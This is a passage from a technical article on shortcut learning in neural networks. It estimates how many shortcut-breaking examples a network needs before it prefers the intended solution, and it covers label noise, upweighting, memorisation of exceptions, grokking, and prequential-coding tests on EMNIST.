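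When the complexity gap is unknown, neither of those designs can distinguish fixed confidence from calibration. A better test is to hold the number of shortcut-breaking examples constant and add only majority data. With 70 shortcut-breaking examples and a calibrated shortcut, a network should use the shortcut at 10,000 examples and the intended solution at 1,000,000, because the threshold falls from 79 to 65. With 250 and fixed confidence, it should instead switch from the intended solution to the shortcut. The direction of the switch would distinguish the two cases without an estimate of $\lambda$.

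Published sweeps are often too coarse to locate the critical count. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the label. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2% at a correlation of 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1.0. The last figure is roughly chance, as expected when no training example breaks the shortcut. In a dataset of tens of thousands of images, a critical count of one or two hundred would fall between 0.95 and 1.0, where the experiment has no measurements.

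### Constants and errors in the complexity gap

Restoring the constant changes the equal-confidence count to

$$m = \frac{\Delta\lambda \ln n + \Delta c}{\ln 9}$$

so each nat of $\Delta c$ moves the threshold by a little under half an example. In the toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, a constant of 1.6 nats moved one predicted crossover from 327 examples to 380. The same 1.6 nats would add less than one example to a count of 210. A small constant matters less here because the complexity gap is 25 times larger than in that transition.

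Curvature is a bigger problem. If the 50 units come from 100 extra parameter directions, each with a curvature of 0.1 as in the earlier example, the penalty falls by 115 nats. This lowers the critical count at 10,000 examples from 210 to 157 with equal confidence, and from 79 to 56 with a calibrated shortcut.

An error in the complexity gap causes a roughly proportional error in the predicted number of shortcut-breaking examples. With equal confidence, doubling the gap exactly doubles the count. With a calibrated shortcut, doubling the gap multiplies the count by 2.3 in a dataset of 10,000 examples, from 79 to 185, and by a smaller factor in larger datasets.

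The gap is also the difference between two estimates, so its relative error can be much larger than theirs. If the estimated complexities are 500 and 550 and each has an independent error of 5%, the gap is 50, give or take 37. The equal-confidence count at 10,000 examples then ranges from about 54 to 366. Real errors could be larger. Chen and colleagues found that the estimator returned negative values for very degenerate solutions unless they tuned its settings. It still ranked the solutions correctly, which is enough to predict that a transition exists but not to predict a count.

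### When the data distribution changes with $n$

The derivation applies Watanabe's theorem beyond its conditions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* states the theorem for $n$ independent draws from one fixed distribution. This condition holds if the minority fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows, but not if the number of shortcut-breaking examples stays fixed, because 70 examples are 0.7% of a dataset of 10,000 and 0.007% of a dataset of a million. Each dataset size then has its own distribution, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the neglected terms stay bounded across sizes.

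For models that can't match the data exactly, *The Local Learning Coefficient* assumes relative finite variance, which roughly means that a setting's excess loss can't fluctuate too much compared with its average. But this condition still applies to only one distribution at a time.

With fixed confidence and a fixed count, the loss gap per example shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the total advantage stays at $2.20\,m$ however large the dataset becomes, and never grows enough to make the constants negligible. *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (Watanabe and Amari, 2003) studies distributions at this kind of distance from a simpler, singular model. It shows that the Bayesian prediction error can be higher or lower than a regular model's, depending partly on the dimension of the parameters that connect the inputs to the hidden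 units. The usual formula therefore can't simply carry over, although the result concerns prediction error and doesn't locate a switch between two solutions.

For the same reason, the fall from 79 to 65 is less certain than the figure of 80 for a fixed 1% minority. A theoretical result for trained networks also points the other way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs agree. It proves that the shortcut can dominate even with enough data to learn the task if the shortcut were absent, and that minority accuracy then tends to zero, including in a case where the minority's share of the data also tends to zero. The result doesn't directly refute the calibrated prediction, because the number of input dimensions grows in the proof, which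 makes the problem harder as the dataset grows.

### Label noise

Wrong labels weaken the evidence in two ways. Suppose annotators flip a fraction $\eta$ of the labels at random. When they flip the label of a waterbird on land, the shortcut's answer becomes right and the intended solution's wrong, so that image cancels a correctly labeled one. On average, $m$ shortcut-breaking examples then count as $m(1 - 2\eta)$. Noise also limits how confident either rule should be, which makes the shortcut's mistakes cheaper. With both rules calibrated to the noisy labels, the total advantage is

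$$A(m,n) = n\left[H\!\left(\eta + (1-2\eta)\frac{m}{n}\right) - H(\eta)\right]$$

For a complexity gap of 50 the critical counts are as follows.

| Labels flipped | Count at 10,000 | Count at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 65 |
| 1% | 113 | 154 |
| 10% | 277 | 393 |

Even 1% label noise is enough to make extra majority data raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Without noise, the shortcut's best confidence keeps rising as the dataset grows, and so does the loss from each mistake. Noise at rate $\eta$ limits that confidence to about $1 - \eta$, so the loss from each mistake levels off while the complexity penalty keeps growing. Few large datasets have less than 1% label noise, so in practice the threshold probably rises with the size of the majority.

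Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reach a similar condition by another route. They study a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples, and they measure complexity by the squared size of the weights. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. In their theorem, the shortcut classifier has the smaller weights, with high probability, if

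$$\text{squared-weight gap} \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut works, so $n(1-\gamma)$ is the number of shortcut-breaking examples, and $C$ is the average complexity added by memorising one example. This formula has no $\ln n$, but it includes the count and the factor $1-2\eta$, as the free energy calculation does. If $C$ stays the same, 10% noise raises the required count by a quarter and 25% noise doubles it. Noise raises the count more in the free energy calculation because it also reduces how much each mistake adds to the loss.

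In Qiao and Low's simulation with 1,000 examples, about 10 of which broke the shortcut, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority without label noise and got steadily worse as they added it. On Waterbirds, 10% noise reduced worst-group accuracy under standard training from 86.7% to 61.4%. The formula at least predicts that noise hurts. With a calibrated shortcut, the 240 shortcut-breaking examples in Waterbirds can outweigh a complexity gap of up to about 112 when the labels are clean, but only about 45 with 10% noise. However, Qiao and Low balanced the four groups during training, and noisy labels can harm a classifier without making it rely on the background, so the drop in accuracy doesn't test those numbers.

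Label noise confined to the minority does more damage per wrong label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this subgroup-concentrated noise and reports that even a method designed for noisy labels degraded substantially under it. Suppose 1% of a dataset breaks the shortcut and annotators mislabel 40% of those images. Only 0.4% of all labels are wrong, but the net evidence falls by 80%, and with fixed confidence the critical count is five times higher. If annotators mislabel more than half of those images, the loss gap reverses and there is no critical count.

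Contrary to all this, *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) reported that adding fresh random label noise to each small batch of training data reduced reliance on the spurious feature. The paper suggests that spurious correlations are more sensitive to noise than causal ones. The network can't memorise fresh noise as it can permanent errors, but averaged over many batches, fresh noise shrinks the loss gap by the same factor of $1 - 2\eta$. The count formula therefore predicts harm here as well, so any benefit must come from something the formula leaves out.

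### Upweighting

A developer who can't collect more shortcut-breaking examples can give the existing ones more weight in the loss. If each counts $k$ times and both rules are 90% confident, the critical count becomes

$$m = \frac{\Delta\lambda\ln n}{k\ln 9}$$

A weight of 10 would reduce the requirement at 10,000 examples from 210 to 21.

Upweighting helps in practice. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identified likely minority examples in Waterbirds without group labels and rebalanced training towards them. Without any new photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% with this method and reached 85.8% when the true group labels guided the rebalancing.

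Methods that find minority examples by their high loss have trouble with noisy labels, as Jo and colleagues point out, because mislabeled examples also have high loss. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 79 shortcut-breaking examples and 1% of labels wrong, a perfect filter for the shortcut's mistakes would select about 177 images, about 99 of them mislabeled majority images. Giving those 99 more weight adds no evidence for the intended solution and increases the effective label noise.

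Even with clean labels, 21 is too low an estimate. The free energy formula assumes independent examples, and ten copies of one photograph contain no more information about waterbirds than one copy. Upweighting increases the loss from the shortcut's mistakes, but a network can reduce that loss with any solution that corrects them, including one that keeps the background rule and memorises those 21 photographs. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples and hardly affect accuracy on majority ones.

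## Can a network keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions?

The count formula compares only the shortcut and the intended solution. A large network can also use the shortcut for most images and memorise the correct label of each shortcut-breaking example. On Waterbirds, such a network would classify by background except on the 240 training images it had memorised. It would classify every training image correctly, as a perfect intended solution would, but still misclassify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

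### What an exception costs

Suppose that storing one exception adds $k$ to the learning coefficient. (In the upweighting formula, $k$ was the weight of an example.) With $m$ exceptions, the memorising solution has complexity $\lambda_s + km$. Its training loss is zero and so is the intended solution's, which leaves only the complexity terms to compare. The intended solution has the lower free energy when

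$$\lambda_i \ln n < (\lambda_s + km)\ln n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{k}$$

The factor $\ln n$ cancels, so for a fixed $k$ the dataset's size doesn't matter. The intended solution must also beat the plain shortcut, so the critical count is the larger of the two thresholds. With 10,000 examples and a complexity gap of 50, the threshold against a plain, calibrated shortcut was 79.

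| Cost per exception, $k$ | Needed to beat the memorising solution | Critical count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 500 |

With $k = 0.25$ and 150 shortcut-breaking examples, the plain shortcut has already lost, because 150 is above the threshold of 79. But storing the exceptions adds only 37.5 units of complexity, while the intended solution adds 50. This puts the memorising solution ahead of the intended one by $12.5 \ln 10{,}000$, or 115 nats. Both have zero training loss, so you can't tell from the training loss which one a network has learned.

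With a calibrated shortcut, a network minimises the total of loss and complexity by memorising either all of the exceptions or none. As it memorises more exceptions, fewer mistakes remain and the shortcut can be more confident, so each remaining mistake adds more loss. If memorising one exception lowers the total, memorising the next therefore lowers it even more.

Upweighting doesn't lower this threshold, because a stored exception has no loss to multiply.

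There is a limit to how compactly a Bayesian learner can store arbitrary exceptions. Its prior has to spread probability over all $\binom{n}{m}$ sets of $m$ images out of $n$ that a network might need to store, so an average set gets a probability of at most $1/\binom{n}{m}$. For 79 images out of 10,000, storing an average set therefore takes at least 458 nats, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.63. The calibrated shortcut's loss on the same data is 461 nats, so storing the exceptions is at best slightly better than getting them wrong. The lower rows of the table therefore apply only when the exceptions are unusually easy to pick out, perhaps because they all came from one camera. The limit may not apply to gradient descent, which doesn't choose solutions by their share of a prior.

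The intended solution may need exceptions of its own. If it gets $e$ training images wrong, perhaps because the birds are blurred, it has to store those too, and the condition becomes

$$m > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{k} + e$$

An error rate of 1% adds 100 to the required count in a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million.

### Worst-group error in larger models

Sagawa and colleagues found evidence of this kind of memorisation in 2020, when they trained models of different sizes on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The task was to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the shortcut was gender. Blonde men were the smallest group. The researchers reweighted the examples during training so that all four groups in each dataset counted equally.

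For CelebA, they varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they extracted features with a fixed, pre-trained network, passed them through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, and trained a logistic regression on the result. They also built a synthetic dataset with the same kind of correlation.

| Dataset | Best small model, worst-group test error | Large models, worst-group test error |
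|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models didn't fit their training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, the best one used 90 random features and misclassified 17.7% of the training examples in its worst group. The large models in the table had no training errors. Unlike worst-group test error, average test error fell as the models got larger.

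This result depended on reweighting. Without it, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. This fits the three-way comparison. Without extra weight on the minority examples, a small model can get them wrong and still reach a low training loss. Reweighting increases the loss from those mistakes, so a model too small to store the exceptions has to learn a rule that covers them. A large model can store them whatever their weight.

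In the synthetic data, each example had 100 measurements of the label with a noise variance of 100, and 100 measurements of the shortcut attribute with a noise variance of 1. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut measurements with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so increasing model size did harm only when the data contained a shortcut.

### The minimum-norm argument

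To explain the result, they analysed a linear model with one core feature (a noisy version of the label), one shortcut feature and a large number $N$ of noise features. With so many noise features, the noise in one training example is nearly at right angles to the noise in any other. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding weight in the direction of that example's noise, which changes the prediction for that example and barely affects the prediction for any other. Each addition makes the weight vector longer.

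As in Qiao and Low's analysis, gradient descent favors the solution with the smallest weights, so the question is whether the shortcut or the core feature needs less weight in total. Sagawa and colleagues proved, with high probability and under conditions that make the shortcut feature much cleaner than the core feature, that

$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

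Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of shortcut-breaking examples, $n$ is the total number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared length of a noise vector, and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound is for a particular solution that ignores the core feature, and the second applies to every solution that ignores the shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the shortcut-breaking examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset, because the core feature is noisy throughout.

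Their main theorem also covers solutions that mix the two features. If no more than 1 example in 2,001 breaks the shortcut, a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, so it applies only to datasets of more than 200,000 examples. Reweighting doesn't help the large model, because the smallest-weight solution is the same with or without it. In a comparable setting, a reweighted model that has no noise features, and so can't memorise, gets less than a quarter of its worst group wrong.

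This argument gives a critical fraction instead of a critical count. If the dataset doubles, a network that uses the core feature has twice as many examples to memorise, so the number of shortcut-breaking examples must double too. In the notation above, the complexity gap is zero and $e$ grows in proportion to $n$. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a core rule could instead be accurate but more complex, and they leave that case to future work. The critical count applies to that case, so their theorem supports the idea that the amount of memorisation each feature requires affects which one the network uses, but it doesn't test the formula $\Delta\lambda/k$.

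### Why discarding majority images helped

If networks favour the shortcut because relying on the core feature would require memorising too many majority examples, removing some of those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded images until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower average and worst-group errors than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

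The two-way formula predicts the opposite. Balancing Waterbirds reduces the shortcut-breaking examples from 240 to 112, because it also discards most of the landbirds on water. With a calibrated shortcut, the largest complexity gap the data can outweigh falls from about 112 to about 29. The simple three-way formula also predicts that balancing hurts, since $m$ falls and $\Delta\lambda/k$ stays the same.

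Allowing the intended solution some errors changes the prediction. If it misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training images and has to store them, it saves $240 - 4{,}795\,\epsilon$ stored images relative to the shortcut on the full dataset and $112 - 224\,\epsilon$ on the balanced one. The saving is larger on the balanced dataset whenever $\epsilon$ is above 2.8%. An error rate that high is plausible for a logistic regression on fixed features, so the result probably reflects how many birds are hard to classify more than the complexity of the rule for classifying them.

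Making memorisation harder also helped. With a strong penalty on large weights, the large reweighted models no longer fitted every training image, and their worst-group error fell. On CelebA, a small model still gave the best result. The penalty did little for models trained without reweighting, whose worst-group error stayed high.

### Later work on memorisation

Larger models aren't always worse on minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting and found no setting in which larger size clearly hurt worst-group performance. On Waterbirds, increasing a pre-trained network from 18 to 152 layers reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

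This rules out a simple rule that more capacity means more reliance on the shortcut, but it doesn't contradict the 2020 result, which depended on reweighting. The larger networks could memorise at least as easily as the smaller ones, and Pham and colleagues trained them until they fitted nearly all the training data. One possible explanation is that a large pre-trained network already has good features for birds, which reduces the complexity gap by more than extra capacity reduces the complexity of memorising an exception. Nobody measured the gap or the complexity of memorising an exception in these experiments.

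*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, which removes a model's ability to memorise. In its simulation, the core feature always predicted the label. The shortcut held for only 90% of training examples but was easier to learn because its feature was larger. When the examples had no noise unique to each one, the model began with the shortcut, then shifted to the core feature and did well on new examples where the shortcut failed. When they did have such noise, the model used it to fit the training examples that broke the shortcut, and kept the shortcut. Memorisation can therefore let a shortcut survive even when the alternative is perfectly reliable.

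Their accompanying theorem is much stronger. According to it, as the number of training examples $n$ grows without limit, a linear model with access to individual noise follows the shortcut on all new inputs if the shortcut holds for more than 50.1% of the training data. No number of shortcut-breaking examples would then be enough to make the model abandon the shortcut. However, the theorem requires only that the number of noise features be much larger than $\log n$, and a linear rule can fit arbitrary labels on at most about twice as many examples as it has features. To memorise a fixed share of a growing dataset, the model would need noise features in proportion to $n$, so the theorem seems to need a stronger condition.

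Bayat and colleagues also designed a training method that reduces the benefit of memorising an example. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. The method also puts more emphasis on minority examples, so the improvement can't all be credited to less memorisation.

Real networks can end up somewhere between the three solutions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* gives the accuracy of a 50-layer network on each Waterbirds minority group:

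| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

The training figures imply that the network got 127 of the 240 shortcut-breaking images right. At its test accuracy, it would have got about 98 right. On this rough count, it memorised about 29 images, handled about 98 with a rule that carries over to new photographs, and got the other 113 wrong. A few neurons seem to hold the memorised examples, since switching off two changed training accuracy on a minority group by up to 12 percentage points, while test accuracy on the minority stayed fairly stable. This is partial memorisation, which should never be optimal according to the calculation for a calibrated shortcut.

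### A critical dataset size for memorisation

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler case that has no shortcut. Grokking is when a network first fits its training data without generalising and only much later starts to answer test questions correctly. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. The network can solve it by memorising the answers or by using a general trigonometric method. In the three-way comparison, every training example is an exception that the memorising solution has to store.

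They compared solutions by the size of the weights each needs to reach a given level of confidence. To measure this for memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that used only the general method needed weights of the same size however many examples they had trained on. So if memorising needs smaller weights than the general method on very small datasets, there must be a critical dataset size at which both need weights of the same size.

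Varma and colleagues used this to predict behaviour that they believed nobody had reported. If a network has learned the general method and then continues training on too few examples, it should go back to memorising. They observed this "ungrokking", with test accuracy dropping sharply from near perfect to near zero as they reduced the dataset. They also predicted correctly that the dataset size at which accuracy drops wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. A stronger penalty counts more heavily against both solutions and leaves the balance between them unchanged, just as $\Delta\lambda/k$ doesn't change if both quantities double.

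They also trained networks from scratch near the threshold, with 10 random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, which the theory allows but doesn't require. The theory's predictions were made in advance, but they covered the existence and behaviour of a threshold, not its numerical value.

In the same experiments, the threshold depended on what the network had already learned. A network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the general method ended at about 0.7 when the dataset shrank to between 800 and 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which solution a network finds.

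The lower figure is probably closer to the point where the two solutions are equally good. In the shrinking experiments, the networks ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights on the same data. The general solution was therefore better, and the networks that started from random weights had not found it, though some might have with more time. If shortcuts behave similarly, a network that learns the shortcut first could need about twice as many shortcut-breaking examples as the formula predicts, although a factor taken from modular addition may not apply to photographs.

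The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects whether a network memorises. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks learned addition modulo 127 from 3,225 examples. They found a general solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorised the examples with a rate of 0.005. Since the number of examples was the same each time, a threshold based on that number alone could not predict all three outcomes.

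It is also unclear whether memorising always requires a higher learning coefficient, as it required larger weights in Varma and colleagues' work. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a general one with a lower coefficient. But Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions an unpublished test in which the memorising network had the smaller coefficient. That test compared two architectures, a wide network and a linear regression, so it doesn't show that $k$ can be negative within one network. It does suggest that anyone using $\Delta\lambda/k$ should measure $k$ instead of assuming it.

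### A fitted boundary between two solutions

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) fitted a trade-off between loss and complexity to the behaviour of trained transformers. In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the input. In one of the paper's three settings, the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The training data comes from $D$ urns. A memorising solution stores the contents of all $D$ urns and infers which one the balls came from. A generalising solution estimates the mix of balls from the draws alone, so it also works on new urns.

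The memorising solution is the complex one here, and it has the lower training loss. It therefore takes the place that the intended solution has in the contest with a shortcut, even though it is the one that fails on new tasks. The model gives the log odds in its favor as

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the generalising solution's average loss minus the memorising solution's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these by running several compression programs on the code and data for each solution and taking the smallest result. The boundary is where $\eta = 0$ and the two solutions have equal posterior probability.

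They fitted the other three parameters to the networks' own predictions, using saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. $\alpha$ sets how quickly the accumulation of evidence slows as training continues, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence. In all three settings, the fitted probabilities correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how closely the networks resembled the memorising solution. The model also did well on combinations of $N$ and $D$ left out of the fit.

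This is good evidence for the form of the trade-off, but weaker evidence that anyone could predict where a boundary lies, because finding the three parameters requires training networks on the task first. The model correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve.

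The exponent on $N$ could affect how much training a network needs to abandon a shortcut. In the free energy formula, total evidence grows in proportion to $n$. Here it grows more slowly, so the $N$ at which $\eta = 0$ is proportional to the complexity penalty raised to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed. But each training step used newly generated data, so the experiments can't separate the effects of more examples and longer training.

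Networks with wider internal layers memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, as if complexity carried less weight in wider networks. This doesn't quite explain the CelebA and Waterbirds results. When a memorised shortcut and the intended solution both have zero training loss, only their complexities matter, and lowering $\beta$ never changes which of $K_M^\beta$ and $K_G^\beta$ is larger. It would only help both of them against the plain shortcut. To raise the critical count, greater width would have to reduce the complexity of memorising an exception relative to that of the intended rule.

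## Does a measured complexity gap predict when a network drops the shortcut?

Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit three parameters to trained networks before they could place their boundary. Marty and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they fitted nothing to the observed changes. They measured the complexity of a shortcut and of an intended solution separately, calculated the dataset size at which an ideal compressor should switch from one to the other, and compared it with the size at which trained networks switched. This is probably the most direct test of the crossover condition in networks trained the ordinary way.

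### Reading complexity off a learning curve

The storage size of a network's weights is a poor measure of how complex its rule is. A network with 850,000 weights takes about 27 million bits to store at standard precision, even if all it has learned is "red means yes".

Prequential coding transmits labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes the first block of labels with the untrained network's predictions. Both sides then train the network on those labels, which gives them identical copies, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block. They retrain from scratch on everything sent so far and repeat. Each label's code length is its loss in bits under the network as it was before training on that label.

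By the end, the receiver has the labels and can train the final network at no extra cost. The message is longer than it would have been if the receiver had owned that network from the start, and Marty and colleagues take the difference as the network's description length:

$$K \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ when the sender transmits it, and $\ell_{\text{final}}$ is the final network's average loss. On a plot of loss against training examples, $K$ is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples.

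In an example with invented numbers, color predicts a yes-or-no label 75% of the time, and the shape of a digit predicts it perfectly. One network can learn only from color and another only from the digit.

| Labels already sent | Size of next block | Bits per label, color only | Bits per label, digit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
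| 400 | 400 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The color network's final loss is 0.81 bits per label. Its loss was 0.19 bits per label higher than that on the first 100 labels and 0.04 higher on the next 100, so its description length is 19 + 4 = 23 bits. The digit network's final loss is 0.15 bits per label, and its excess loss in the first five blocks totals 85 + 80 + 140 + 180 + 160 = 645 bits. The complexity gap is therefore 622 bits and the loss gap is 0.66 bits per label, which puts the crossover at 622 / 0.66, or about 942 examples.

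That figure assumes the compressor has to encode the finished digit rule, but it could use a cruder one. The digit network trained on 400 labels has a loss of 0.60, and its excess measured against that level is only 125 bits. Sending $n$ labels then takes $125 + 0.60n$ bits, compared with $23 + 0.81n$ for color, so using the digit takes fewer bits after about 486 examples.

Marty and colleagues therefore draw one such line for each stage of learning and each feature. At every dataset size they take the lowest line, and together these lowest segments form the lower envelope. The predicted transition is the dataset size at which the envelope switches from one feature's line to another's. In the example, using the envelope nearly halves the predicted size.

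### Digits, colors and watermarks

The real task used EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, images labeled "below 5" were green and the others were red, and in the second, the colors were swapped. When most images come from the first environment, "red means at least 5" is a good shortcut, and every image from the second environment breaks it.

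Some versions had a third cue, a watermark of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment had its own bank of watermark patterns. A watermark alone carries no information about the label, but it identifies the environment, and a network can use the environment and the color together to determine the label. To use this cue fully, the network has to memorise every pattern in both banks, so the experimenters could make the rule more complex by enlarging the banks.

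They ran two main scenarios:

| | Images from the second environment | Labels flipped at random | Watermark | Expected change as data grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | none | none | color to digit |
| B | 50% | 15% | 50 patterns per bank | digit to watermark |

To get a candidate that used only one feature, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which they had shuffled everything else. When they shuffled the digits, for example, only the color still carried information about the label. They measured each candidate's complexity from its learning curve on the shuffled data, and its loss per label on unshuffled test images.

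The network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. At each dataset size, it was trained from new random weights until its loss stopped improving. Results were averaged over ten runs at sizes up to 500 and three runs at larger sizes. A larger network would have taken a lot of compute, because each point on a learning curve requires a complete training run.

A trained network's reliance on a feature was measured by how far accuracy fell when that feature was shuffled across the test images. The observed transition is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

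This isn't quite the point at which a network abandons the shortcut. Suppose a network is always right when color and digit agree, and follows the digit on a fraction $q$ of the images where they conflict. If a fraction $p$ of the data breaks the color rule, the two drops in accuracy are

$$\text{color shuffled: } \left(\tfrac12 - p\right)(1-q), \qquad \text{digit shuffled: } \tfrac12\, q$$

They are equal when $q = (\tfrac12 - p)/(1-p)$. In scenario A, $q$ is one-third, so at the observed transition such a network would still get two-thirds of the shortcut-breaking images wrong, which is worse than guessing. With a 2% minority, it would get about half of them wrong. Reaching 90% worst-group accuracy will take more data than these transition sizes.

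### How good is a correlation of 0.976?

Marty and colleagues report that the predicted and observed transitions coincided in both scenarios. They then varied the share of images that broke the color rule, the share of flipped labels and the number of watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed transition sizes was 0.976.

A correlation doesn't measure absolute agreement, since it would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly three times the observed size. Their plot is better evidence, because it includes the line where prediction equals observation, and they describe the points as close to it. But they don't give a typical ratio of predicted to observed size, or say whether they calculated the correlation from the sizes or their logarithms.

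The correlation is also probably based on only a few dozen points. The paper lists minority fractions from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02, and label-flip probabilities from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. (The values in scenarios A and B, 0.25 and 0.15, lie outside these ranges.) A value of zero can't produce a transition, because the simpler feature is then never wrong. That leaves about ten usable values in each sweep, plus however many bank sizes between 1 and 100 the experiments included.

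Pooling two kinds of transition could also inflate the correlation. Suppose half the points were color-to-digit transitions near 500 images and half digit-to-watermark transitions near 20,000. The logarithms of the predicted and observed values would correlate at about 0.976 even if each half had random scatter of about a third and no relation between prediction and observation. Computing the correlation separately for each sweep would rule this out.

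The experimenters set the loss gap themselves, which also weakens the color sweep as a test of the complexity gap. Suppose the complexity gap is 300 bits throughout, the shortcut is calibrated, and the digit rule is perfect.

| Images that break the color rule | Loss gap, bits per label | Predicted total | Critical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 | 2,121 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 1,048 | 52 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 640 | 64 |
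| 20% | 0.722 | 416 | 83 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 370 | 92 |

The predicted total changes by a factor of nearly six even though the complexity gap stays constant. Someone who guessed a single complexity gap for the whole sweep could therefore also get a high correlation. The watermark sweep is a better test because the complexity changes while the loss gap should stay about the same.

The published account of the watermark sweep is inconsistent. According to the main text, a larger bank makes the watermark rule more complex and delays the transition to it, but according to the figure's caption, the transition happens earlier. The main text must be right about the theory, because a more complex rule needs more data before its lower loss outweighs its added complexity. The caption describes the effect of complexity in the same words as the effect of predictiveness, so "earlier" is probably a copying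 error.

The table also gives the conversion to a critical count. In scenario A, one image in four breaks the color rule, so a transition at 1,000 images means a critical count of 250. Each shortcut-breaking image therefore accounts for 0.811 / 0.25, or about 3.2 bits of complexity gap. At a 2% minority, each accounts for about 7.1 bits because the shortcut is more confident. The experiments tested minorities as small as 2%, but not 0.1%, where the total and the critical count differ most.

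### Is the prediction independent of the thing it predicts?

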